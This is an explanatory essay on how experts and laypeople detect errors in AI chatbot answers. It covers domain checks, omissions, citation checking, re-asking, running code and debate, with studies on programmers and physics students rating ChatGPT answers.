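The simplest check is whether a claim agrees with known facts. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from acoustics. Blade-vortex interaction (BVI) noise is the sound a rotor blade makes when it meets swirling air from another blade. An AI system expanded "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" and then discussed monopoles, which are the wrong type of sound source, since this noise involves dipoles. A specialist in rotor noise knows both what the abbreviation means and which type of source is involved. The check fails when the expert's knowledge is missing,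 outdated or wrong.

An expert can also check whether a size, dose or unit is plausible. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), a dietitian wanted advice on Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, to include a fluid target in ounces equal to half the person's weight in pounds. For a 160-pound person, that is 80 ounces, or about 2.4 litres. If a chatbot applied the rule to the weight in kilograms, it would get 36 ounces, just over a litre, and a dietitian would probably notice that this was low. The check requires a sense of normal ranges and doesn't catch wrong figures within them, so it might well have missed the invented claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%.

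Each part of an answer can look reasonable even when the rules of the field make the combination impossible. One engineer in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked how a safety system helped during "nominal operation", meaning normal running. The system works only in a crash, which can't be normal running, and the AI missed the contradiction. Anyone can spot an answer that gives two dates for one event, but only someone who knows how the equipment works would see this conflict. Checking whether the parts fit together can't catch an error that the rest of the answer is consistent with. The discussion of monopoles, for example, fit the wrong meaning of BVI.

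In a completeness check, an expert looks for whether an answer leaves out something that any competent answer would contain. The expert needs a mental list of the necessary content, and the check can't reveal false statements in the answer.

Advice that is right in general can be wrong for the person who asked. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) collected the reasons that ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists gave for preferring one AI answer to another. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. To check whether an answer fits the case, an expert must know which details would change the advice and have those details. If someone asks about an antibiotic without mentioning an allergy, a specialist can object that the answer should have asked about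 allergies, but can't tell that the drug is dangerous for this person.

### Noticing what is missing

Omissions are harder for an expert to notice than false statements because nothing on the page points to them. One question in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues was how engineers had tested a set of microphones before using them. The answer correctly named all four measurements, including sensitivity and background noise, but left out the test conditions, such as the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration. The experts considered the answer misleading because the results depend on those conditions.

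*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often medical answers have such gaps. It used 100 cases built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower as an error of commission.

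Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues note that a trusted answer that is incomplete "looks identical to one that is comprehensive". Answers that recommended nothing would have had severe errors in 37% of cases.

The scoring was strict, and actions that an answer implied but did not state often counted as omissions. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might consider too obvious to write down. But in another medical benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), all six models also had a higher average score for harm from omissions than for harm from what they recommended.

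Experts who list what an answer should contain before reading it are less likely to base the list on the answer. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* had five dietitians and five mathematics teachers write criteria for good answers, then read three AI answers to each question and revise their criteria. The dietitians' first criteria for a breakfast cereal included limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre and protein. Neither group of experts had any criteria about visual formatting at first, though laypeople did. After reading the answers, the dietitians added an average of 1.4 formatting criteria and the teachers 1.8.

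Reading the answers also helped the experts think of content to check. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet after seeing an answer that did so. The groups were small, but the results suggest that experts should list what to check before reading the answers and expect to add to the list as they read.

### A worked example

Suppose a teacher wants a class to measure the pattern that a green laser makes after passing through a diffraction grating, a plate with many fine parallel lines. The laser's wavelength is 532 nanometres and the grating has 600 lines per millimetre. The screen is 2 metres away and 1.5 metres wide. The teacher asks a chatbot what to expect and how to run the activity, and gets this invented answer:

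> A diffraction grating works by refraction, with each groove acting as a tiny prism. With your laser and grating, the first bright spot will appear at an angle of 1.8°, about 6 cm from the centre of the screen. You will see at least five spots on each side. Measuring the second spot rather than the first will give the best accuracy, because a small ruler error matters less there.

The answer has good surface cues. It is fluent and confident, and it includes an explanation, exact figures and a practical tip with a reason. A novice with a calculator could even confirm that an angle of 1.8° gives a distance of about 6 cm at 2 metres.

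A physicist would notice a factual error in the first sentence. Refraction is the bending of light as it passes from one material into another. A grating works by diffraction, in which light spreads from each line and the waves reinforce one another in certain directions. A real AI system made a similar mistake in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues. It said a diffractive optic works through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion", and an expert objected that it had left out diffraction, the process in the device's name.

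The figures also look wrong to anyone who has used such a grating, because the first spot should be much further out. The angle θ of each spot follows from this formula:

d sin θ = mλ

Here d is the distance between neighbouring lines (1/600 of a millimetre), λ is the wavelength, and m is the number of the spot, counting outward from the centre.

| Spot | sin θ | Angle | Distance from the centre of the screen |
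|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.319 | 18.6° | 67 cm |
| Second | 0.638 | 39.7° | 166 cm |
| Third | 0.958 | 73.3° | 665 cm |
| Fourth | 1.277 | impossible | none |

The answer's figures would be about right for a grating with 60 lines per millimetre, so the chatbot may have made an error by a factor of ten. A physicist who missed that error could still reject the claim about five spots, because a sine can't be greater than 1, which limits this laser and grating to three spots on each side. The claim is consistent with the rest of the answer, since a grating with 60 lines per millimetre would produce more than five.

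The tip about measuring the second spot is good general advice, but it fails here because the screen extends only 75 cm to each side of the centre, and the second spot would be 166 cm away.

The answer also omits advice on protecting the pupils' eyes, which matters because the beams that miss the screen continue into the room. Correcting every sentence would not reveal this omission, but a teacher who expects safety advice in any answer about lasers would look for it.

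### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

Martin-Boyle and colleagues wanted to know which errors experts notice by themselves. They built a system that finds relevant sentences in scientific papers and passes them to Mixtral, a fairly small open model, which writes an answer. Two scientists on the research team asked it 68 questions about papers they had written and commented on each answer. The team drew up a list of error types from these comments.

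Ten other scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then tested the list. They came from fields such as aeroacoustics, materials science and computer engineering, and had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions. In a two-hour session, they read the answers for the first time and said aloud what they thought. They then went through the answers again with 34 questions based on the list of errors.

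To test the system, one expert combined easy and hard parts in the same question, and another wrote misleading questions to see whether the system would go along with them. All ten experts compared answers with their papers and were strict about numbers, tables and equations.

The final list has 20 error types in seven categories:

| Category | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Differences of up to 16% between results, where the paper had 1% to 14% |
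| Invented content | A reference to page 13 of a ten-page article |
| Incomplete answer | The limitations of a method, without the main one |
| Misread question | What diffractive optics do, when the question was how people make them |
| Failure to combine sources | A theme "in all three papers", when there were four |
| Poor formatting | A long answer to a simple question |
| System failure | A statement that the paper had no numerical results, when they were in a table |

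Without the list of 34 questions, all ten experts noticed that the system had misinterpreted something in a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. But only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Others found false citations by chance, including one who saw an error in their own name. When the questions directed them to the citations, more experts found invented details. The paper's text names five of these experts, while its table counts eight.

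Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts did not know AI systems often invent citations, and that checking citations takes time. The type of knowledge required may also matter. Scientists remember the argument of a paper they wrote, so they notice a wrong account of it, but most have to look up the page numbers of the works they cited.

The list may not fully explain the errors that the experts found later, because they were also reading the answers a second time. The researchers didn't have a complete count of the errors, so they couldn't calculate what share the experts caught. The experts also disagreed about quality, and some wanted technical detail that others found wordy. Newer models probably make some of these errors less often. But people judging answers about their own papers have about as much relevant knowledge as anyone could, and most of them still did not check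 the citations.

### How mathematicians and students read proofs

Experts' spoken accounts may not match how they read. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock used cameras hidden in a computer screen to record the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students. They read six short arguments and judged whether each was a valid proof.

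Three of the arguments had clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected all three every time, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgements, about half. One was meant to prove that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its logic was sound except for one false step, the assumption that any number with that remainder can be divided by a prime with the same remainder. The number 9 is a counterexample because it leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves a remainder of 3.

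Students and mathematicians took about the same time overall, but students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Formulae are a surface cue that can make an argument look rigorous, but students looked at them only slightly longer in total (370 seconds against 349). The percentages differed mainly because the mathematicians spent more time on the words, which contained most of the logic.

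The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often than the students, 79 times per proof compared with 53. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suggest that the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another. In the argument about primes, the mathematicians looked back and forth more often at steps that needed an unstated reason than at other steps, and this difference was larger than among the students. Chi and colleagues similarly found that physics experts drew more conclusions from largely the same words. However, eye movements don't show what people are thinking.

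The later dispute was about a different claim, which mathematicians had made in earlier interviews, that they skim a proof before reading it closely. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of skimming, because the mathematicians took on average half of their reading time to reach the last line. Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, who also study mathematics education, reanalysed the data and argued that averages hid differences between readings and that mathematicians often did skim. In *Skimming* (2013), Inglis and Alcock replied that a single early glance at the last line could be an accident. One mathematician had looked there after 0.6% of the reading time but did not return until 51%.

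The proofs were also much shorter than those in research papers, so mathematicians may have had no need to skim them. For *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (2018), Inglis and Alcock recorded ten mathematicians reading papers they had chosen from their own fields. Apart from stray glances, none reached the last third of the paper in the first third of their reading time. Yet in an earlier survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a proof first. They may have misremembered how they read, or they may use "skim" to describe a reading that lasts a whole hour.

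The dispute over skimming is a reason for caution about experts' accounts of how they check answers, though it does not affect the finding about formulae and words. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejía-Ramos, 2011), mathematicians also said that they sometimes rely on the authority of others who have read a proof instead of checking it themselves.

### When an answer "sounds off"

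An expert may distrust an answer before they can say why. One mathematician in the 2012 study stopped at the phrase "By the properties of e" and said "that's the bit that worries me about it", but thought the proof was probably valid. Such a feeling could be a domain check that the expert has not yet put into words, or a reaction to a surface cue such as clumsy wording.

Experts can make judgements they can't explain. Inglis and Alcock mention chicken sexers, who identify the sex of day-old chicks with more than 98% accuracy but apparently can't describe how they do it. However, a chick's sex becomes obvious as it grows, so others can confirm that chicken sexers are usually right. An expert who has a bad feeling about an AI answer may never find out whether that feeling was correct.

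Research on the Moses illusion suggests how the feeling might arise. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer two, although they know it was Noah. According to the account favoured in *The Moses illusion*, readers first register a possible mismatch with what they know, and then look more closely. Moses is so similar to Noah that many readers never register the mismatch, but the illusion disappears if the question names Nixon. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested people on errors in their own fields and found that expertise reduced the illusion.

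If this account is right, the feeling that an answer "sounds off" can be the first stage of a domain check, and the expert should follow it with the second, looking for the claim that caused the feeling. Rewording the answer can help, because a doubt that remains when the same claim appears in different words is probably about the content. The lack of a bad feeling is weaker evidence, because errors that closely resemble the truth are the least likely to cause one. For example, a tired physicist could easily miss "refraction" in place of "diffraction".

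### Just outside the specialty

Experts in the same field often disagree. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, dietitians and psychologists agreed with others in their profession about which of two answers was better 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Specialists in neighbouring areas may also apply different standards. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge an undergraduate calculus argument. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

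When the researchers showed participants who had accepted the argument a reason that others had given for rejecting it, most did not change their minds. This suggests that the applied mathematicians had not simply missed a flaw. Participants seem to have disagreed about how much a proof may leave unstated, which more knowledge of calculus would not settle.

In medicine, working outside one's specialty may matter more for completeness. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for cases that primary care doctors had found difficult enough to send to a specialist. The physicians wrote better plans when they could use GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, but they often left out appropriate recommendations it gave. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's own plans.

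A generalist can probably recognise an implausible dose in such a case, but may not know which of several sensible tests a specialist would consider essential. That would explain why the physicians left out good recommendations, though they may also have thought some were too obvious to include. The study had no group of specialists doing the same task, so it can't show how much of the problem came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

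## Checks that need little knowledge of the field

A person who knows nothing about rotor noise or bowel disease can still test some of an answer's content. They can open a cited source, ask the question again, look for contradictions within the answer, run code, or read an argument for the opposite conclusion. Unlike domain checks, these general checks rely on evidence other than the judge's own knowledge, such as a web page or a second answer. They take more effort than noticing a surface cue, and each misses some errors.

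### An early test with GPT-3.5

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied whether a chatbot could help people judge 200 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. The researchers divided 80 online workers into five groups that saw different material, and each worker judged 20 claims. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

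| Material shown with the claim | Correct judgements when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Correct judgements when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The verdict, explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for and against, without a verdict | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people with the explanation judged 74% of claims correctly and people with the passages 73%, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claim. People took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help, and they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Adding the passages to the explanation did not clearly solve this problem. Each group had only 16 people,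 who saw four or five wrong explanations each, so the figures in the last column are rough.

### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied replies to patients, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first response was wrong 13 times, and people kept the wrong answer in nine of those cases. Participants said explanations, contradictions and sources influenced how far they relied on ChatGPT, so the researchers measured the effects of all three in a larger experiment.

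The 308 participants, all U.S. adults, each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the internet and did not tell them which answers were right.

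| Share of people who gave Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

People relied on Theta more when it explained its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources made people about six percentage points more likely to accept right answers and ten points less likely to accept wrong ones. When a wrong answer had no sources, adding an explanation raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. It also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%, so an explanation can discourage people from checking further.

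People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues caution that this is probably because of how they chose the questions. They wrote 32 questions from books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. The wrong answers therefore seemed more plausible than the right ones. The results may not apply to questions people already know something about.

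Theta was also wrong far more often than real chatbots of the time, which affects the choice between showing sources alone and showing them with an explanation. Adding the explanation raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a more accurate AI, the explanation would improve people's overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 57% of the time (8.7 ÷ 15.2), but people would still catch fewer of the AI's errors.

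### Contradictions within an answer

A reader can find a contradiction just by comparing the sentences of an answer. A contradiction shows that at least one of the statements is false, but not which one. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of its 12 explanations for right answers did. In one of the three, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half.

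People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those without one. Contradictions evidently put some people off, but they occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. A later experiment with Theta, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), also found that people relied less on inconsistent responses, although they still relied on them 62% of the time. Among people who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines, the figure was 57%.

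In the experiment by Si and colleagues, a contradiction was the most common reason people gave for rightly rejecting an explanation (41%). For example, GPT-3.5 denied a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models probably make such plain mistakes less often, so checking for contradictions may now catch fewer errors. Readers also miss contradictions, as they often did with the altered conclusions in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues.

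### What opening a source can reveal

Readers can check an answer by reading the sources it cites, whereas the number of citations is only a surface cue. They may find that a source does not exist or does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers and clinical trials in three AI models' answers to biomedical research questions. The source fully supported the claim in 37% of cases and partly supported it in 47%. In the other 16%, the model had cited the wrong source. An AI made these judgements, and a second AI put the share of wrong sources at 11%.

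*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) studied Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results, on medical questions. An automated check found that the cited pages supported 47% of the 12,175 cited statements it could assess. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes another study in which only about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. The two studies covered different AI systems and subjects and may have set different standards for support, so they do not give a single failure rate.

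A well-formed citation can mislead because of how a model produces it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research that traced the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. The research found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

Whether a claim has a supporting source does not settle whether it is true. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable association between citing the wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded. The source may also be written by AI. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages cited by AI search engines as AI-generated, although such detectors make mistakes. Judging whether a real source is reliable can require field knowledge the reader lacks.

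### How often people open sources

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of their visits to results pages with an Overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of those pages, compared with 16% of pages without one. The researchers tracked only the first three sources in each Overview. Many searches are also too trivial to check, so people may open sources more often when an answer matters to them.

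Participants in experiments check sources more often, perhaps because they know that researchers are studying them. In the Theta experiment, participants opened a source for 26% of the responses that included sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 opened one every time.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions. People who received citations could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 9.8% of answers. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had taken them at random from answers to other questions. But when people looked at the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

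Checking every citation takes long enough to remove much of the convenience of asking an AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that when answers from four AI search engines included citations, they had nine on average. At one minute each, checking them all would take nine minutes. In the Theta experiment, people spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not.

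That extra minute was associated with better answers. When Theta was wrong, 37% of people who opened a source answered correctly, compared with 24% of those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The other 63% of people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer, although the sources were relevant and generally accurate.

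People can also question the chatbot. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an AI to classify 489,283 exchanges from real conversations with chatbots. Among users who replied to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked, 28.7% asked for support or disputed it. The chatbots referred to an outside authority, such as research or experts, in about 32% of these responses, but gave a web address in only 1.3%. The 32% figure is probably too high, because a third of the detected references in a sample appeared to be classification errors. Some links may also be missing from the records, which do not show whether people opened the others.

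Whether people check may depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could consult any website or another AI, and a browser extension recorded their visits. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots. Some always checked, which meant spending time on right answers, and others never did and so accepted wrong ones.

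### Asking again

Asking a chatbot the same question again takes a few seconds and can expose an error that varies between attempts, such as an invented date, but not one that the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

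Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer to 10 of them every time. Asking again can expose the other 10 errors. If a larger model gets only 12 questions wrong but also repeats 10 of its errors every time, asking again can expose only two. The larger model is more accurate, but asking again can catch a smaller share of its errors.

Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that measures how much a model's answers vary. It separated right answers from inconsistent errors well, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse. The detector can do worse than guessing because the model never varies these errors but sometimes varies its right answers.

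Asking a different model can help, because models often make different errors. Of the questions on which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B consistently made the same error, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B consistently made that error too on only 9.6%. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted another AI tended to answer more accurately, whereas those who searched the web did not. Participants chose how to check, so some of this difference may reflect who chose to consult another AI. If two models disagree, a novice learns that at least one is wrong but still has to choose between them.

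Challenging a chatbot within the same conversation appears less useful. In the first study by Kim and colleagues, participants returned to their questions and tried follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. Participants kept their final answer in 44 of 47 cases, and some became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself. Models often change an answer when a user objects, so a change does not prove that the original answer was wrong.

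### Running code

Even someone who can't read code can run it to check whether it works. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjust how much they rely on an assistant when they learn whether it was right. Without this feedback, they may keep relying on an assistant that is always wrong.

A program that runs without an error message can still produce wrong results. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a person who tries only recent years will find nothing wrong. It fails for 1900 and 2100 because a century year is a leap year only if divisible by 400, but someone who knows to try 1900 is already making a domain check.

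To test a program, a novice needs to know what some of the results should be. Running unfamiliar code also has risks, such as deleted files.

### Reading the opposite argument

An answer usually presents only the case for its own conclusion. By also reading an argument for the opposite conclusion, a person can find a fact that the answer left out, though this takes about twice as much reading. Si and colleagues showed one group GPT-3.5's arguments for and against each claim, to counter explanations that were convincing but wrong.

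Compared with a single explanation, the two arguments raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when GPT-3.5's usual verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the verdict was right. At those rates, two arguments are better than one explanation only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, so people did worse overall with two arguments.

People most often decided by comparing how convincing the two arguments were, but a false argument can be the more convincing one. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. He was third in the argument for the claim and fifth in the argument against it, so a reader who did not know the ranking had no sure way to choose. In about a quarter of cases, both arguments reached the same conclusion because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the other side. This gave readers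 a useful clue, but a stronger model may argue for a false claim more successfully.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of the model each defended one of them, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another experiment, participants could question a single copy of the model that defended one statement, true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

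The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, because the researchers had deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topics. Part of its rise therefore only brought it up to chance, and it finished about eight points above that. Earlier experiments, reviewed by Carro and colleagues, had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could draw on a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise it did not consistently help judges more than answering directly.

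In these debates, one side always defended the true statement. When a reader asks a chatbot to argue against its own answer, both sides may be wrong, for example if the question is which of ten drugs suits a patient.

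## Programmers and students who preferred wrong answers

*Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Programmers in the study chose the human answer almost twice as often as ChatGPT's, though they did prefer some wrong answers. Journalists and researchers have nevertheless cited the study as evidence that people prefer wrong AI answers when they are well written.

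### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

Kabir and colleagues selected 517 questions, each with an answer the asker had accepted. The set included popular and obscure questions from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers put each question to the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, and checked the response against the accepted answer, official documentation and tutorials.

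They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% verbose, meaning repetitive, off-topic or padded with unnecessary background. The answers were on average only about 25% longer than the human ones. ChatGPT was wrong more often on obscure questions (58%) than on popular ones (45%), and readers would probably find fewer other sources on the obscure ones.

In over half of the wrong answers (54%), ChatGPT misunderstood the question. For example, someone asked how to use two features of C++, but ChatGPT explained the benefits of the principle behind them. When the code was wrong, the usual causes were faulty logic (48%) and misused or invented functions or libraries (39%). Only 2% of the code errors were in syntax, the grammar of a programming language, so most of the faulty code would have looked normal at a glance.

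Twelve people then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones. Eleven were university students, mostly graduates, and one was a software engineer. Eight rated themselves proficient programmers, three competent and one a beginner. They had 20 minutes to work through eight questions, each with a human answer and a ChatGPT answer in random order and matching format. They could search the web and read documentation, but couldn't use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They finished about five questions on average, which produced 56 pairs of ratings.

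| Average rating out of 5 | Human answers | ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

Chance could explain the difference in comprehensiveness but not the others. Participants therefore rated the two sets about equally complete but the human answers much more correct. A strong halo effect from completeness would have brought the correctness ratings closer together.

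Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They also had to say whether the first answer, the second or neither was incorrect, and they failed to identify the incorrect answer 39% of the time. Guessing at random among these three options would fail about two-thirds of the time.

In interviews, ten of the twelve said that correctness influenced their preferences, and eight mentioned qualities such as conciseness and completeness. Six mentioned language style. Four of them liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured writing, and two preferred the casual tone of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

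Ten participants said they checked answers by reading them for logical flaws. Seven looked up unfamiliar terms and read documentation, and four compared the two answers with each other. When the researchers asked why they had missed an error, seven cited ChatGPT's thorough, readable and apparently logical explanations, and six cited their own lack of expertise. According to Kabir and colleagues, participants noticed obvious errors but often missed or underestimated errors that could be confirmed only with documentation or a programming tool. Two participants preferred an answer even though its error was obvious.

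The researchers did not tell participants which answers came from ChatGPT, but participants guessed correctly 81% of the time, mostly from the style and length. Their opinions of chatbots could therefore have affected their ratings.

### What the 77% means

The 77% is weak evidence that errors made answers more attractive, because most of the ChatGPT answers on offer were wrong. Kabir and colleagues had picked five questions that ChatGPT got wrong and three that it got right, so 62.5% of its answers were wrong. If participants had ignored correctness, about the same share of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. They preferred only about 20 ChatGPT answers, so the difference between 62.5% and 77% amounts to about three answers, which could easily be due to chance.

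Participants chose a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27% of all pairs (0.35 × 0.77). If ChatGPT was wrong in 62.5% of the pairs, participants chose its answer in 43% of the pairs where it was wrong (0.27 ÷ 0.625) and, by the same method, in 21% of the pairs where it was right. The 43% supports the popular reading better than the 77% does, because it measures how often programmers chose a wrong answer over an accepted human one.

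However, the share of rated pairs in which ChatGPT was wrong may not have been 62.5%. Participants all saw the questions in the same order, could skip unfamiliar topics, and on average ran out of time before the end. If the questions that ChatGPT got wrong came early, it could have been wrong in 77% of the rated pairs, and the 43% would fall to 35%. The published percentages are not enough to tell whether this happened, and they do not correspond to whole numbers of choices, since 34.82% of 56 pairs is 19.5.

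The study's early version also gave inconsistent figures for how often participants preferred ChatGPT's answers, with 39% in the abstract and 35% in the results section. The abstract probably used the wrong number, since 39% matches the share of errors that participants missed. ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* repeated the 39% figure. Tech Monitor reported that 34% of users preferred ChatGPT's answers, but the study measured a share of choices, and a programmer could prefer ChatGPT's answer to one question and the human answer to the next.

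Most participants were experienced programmers, so the study does not show that only novices are at risk. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's expertise in a question's topic and whether they missed errors in the answer. But the study had twelve participants, who rated their own expertise, so the test could have failed to detect even a strong relationship.

### Physics students and a glass of water

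In February 2023, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein gave three mechanics questions to 102 first- and second-year physics students in Germany, 97 of whom were included in the analysis (*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, 2023). Each question came with four answers attributed to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT (again GPT-3.5) had written only three, all of them flawed. The researchers had written the fourth, which was correct.

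Before reading the answers, students estimated how many of six points they would have earned on the question in an exam. They then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The researchers combined these ratings into one score for scientific accuracy and another for language.

The easiest question was whether a solid or a hollow cylinder rolls down a slope faster. In one answer, ChatGPT correctly chose the solid cylinder but said the reason was its greater moment of inertia, or resistance to changes in rotation. The solid cylinder's moment of inertia is smaller, but a student who checked only the conclusion would have missed the error. On average, students rated the correct answer 4.0 for accuracy and the three flawed ones about 2.1, calculated from the published averages. The ratings for language were much closer, at 4.1 and about 3.6, so students could evidently find an answer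 well written and still reject its physics.

To see how knowledge affected the ratings, the researchers measured the gap between each student's accuracy rating for the correct answer and their average for the three flawed ones.

| Question | Students' experience of the topic | Variation in the gap associated with self-rated knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling cylinders | Most had done the same exercise weeks before | 14% |
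| Waves | An application of recent lessons | 11% |
| Paper scraps in stirred water | A new problem combining several ideas | No detectable relationship |

On the first two questions, students who expected to do well generally distinguished more sharply between the correct and flawed answers, though the result for waves was barely statistically significant. On the third question, confident students did no better than the others, perhaps because few of them had the knowledge the problem required.

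That question was why scraps of paper gather at the centre of the bottom of a glass after someone stirs the water. Friction with the bottom slows the water there, and this creates a secondary current that carries the scraps toward the centre. One ChatGPT answer was instead that the scraps rise, sink because they are heavier than water, and come to rest in the middle through a "natural balancing of the currents". That phrase sounds like an explanation but gives no reason why the currents lead to the middle.

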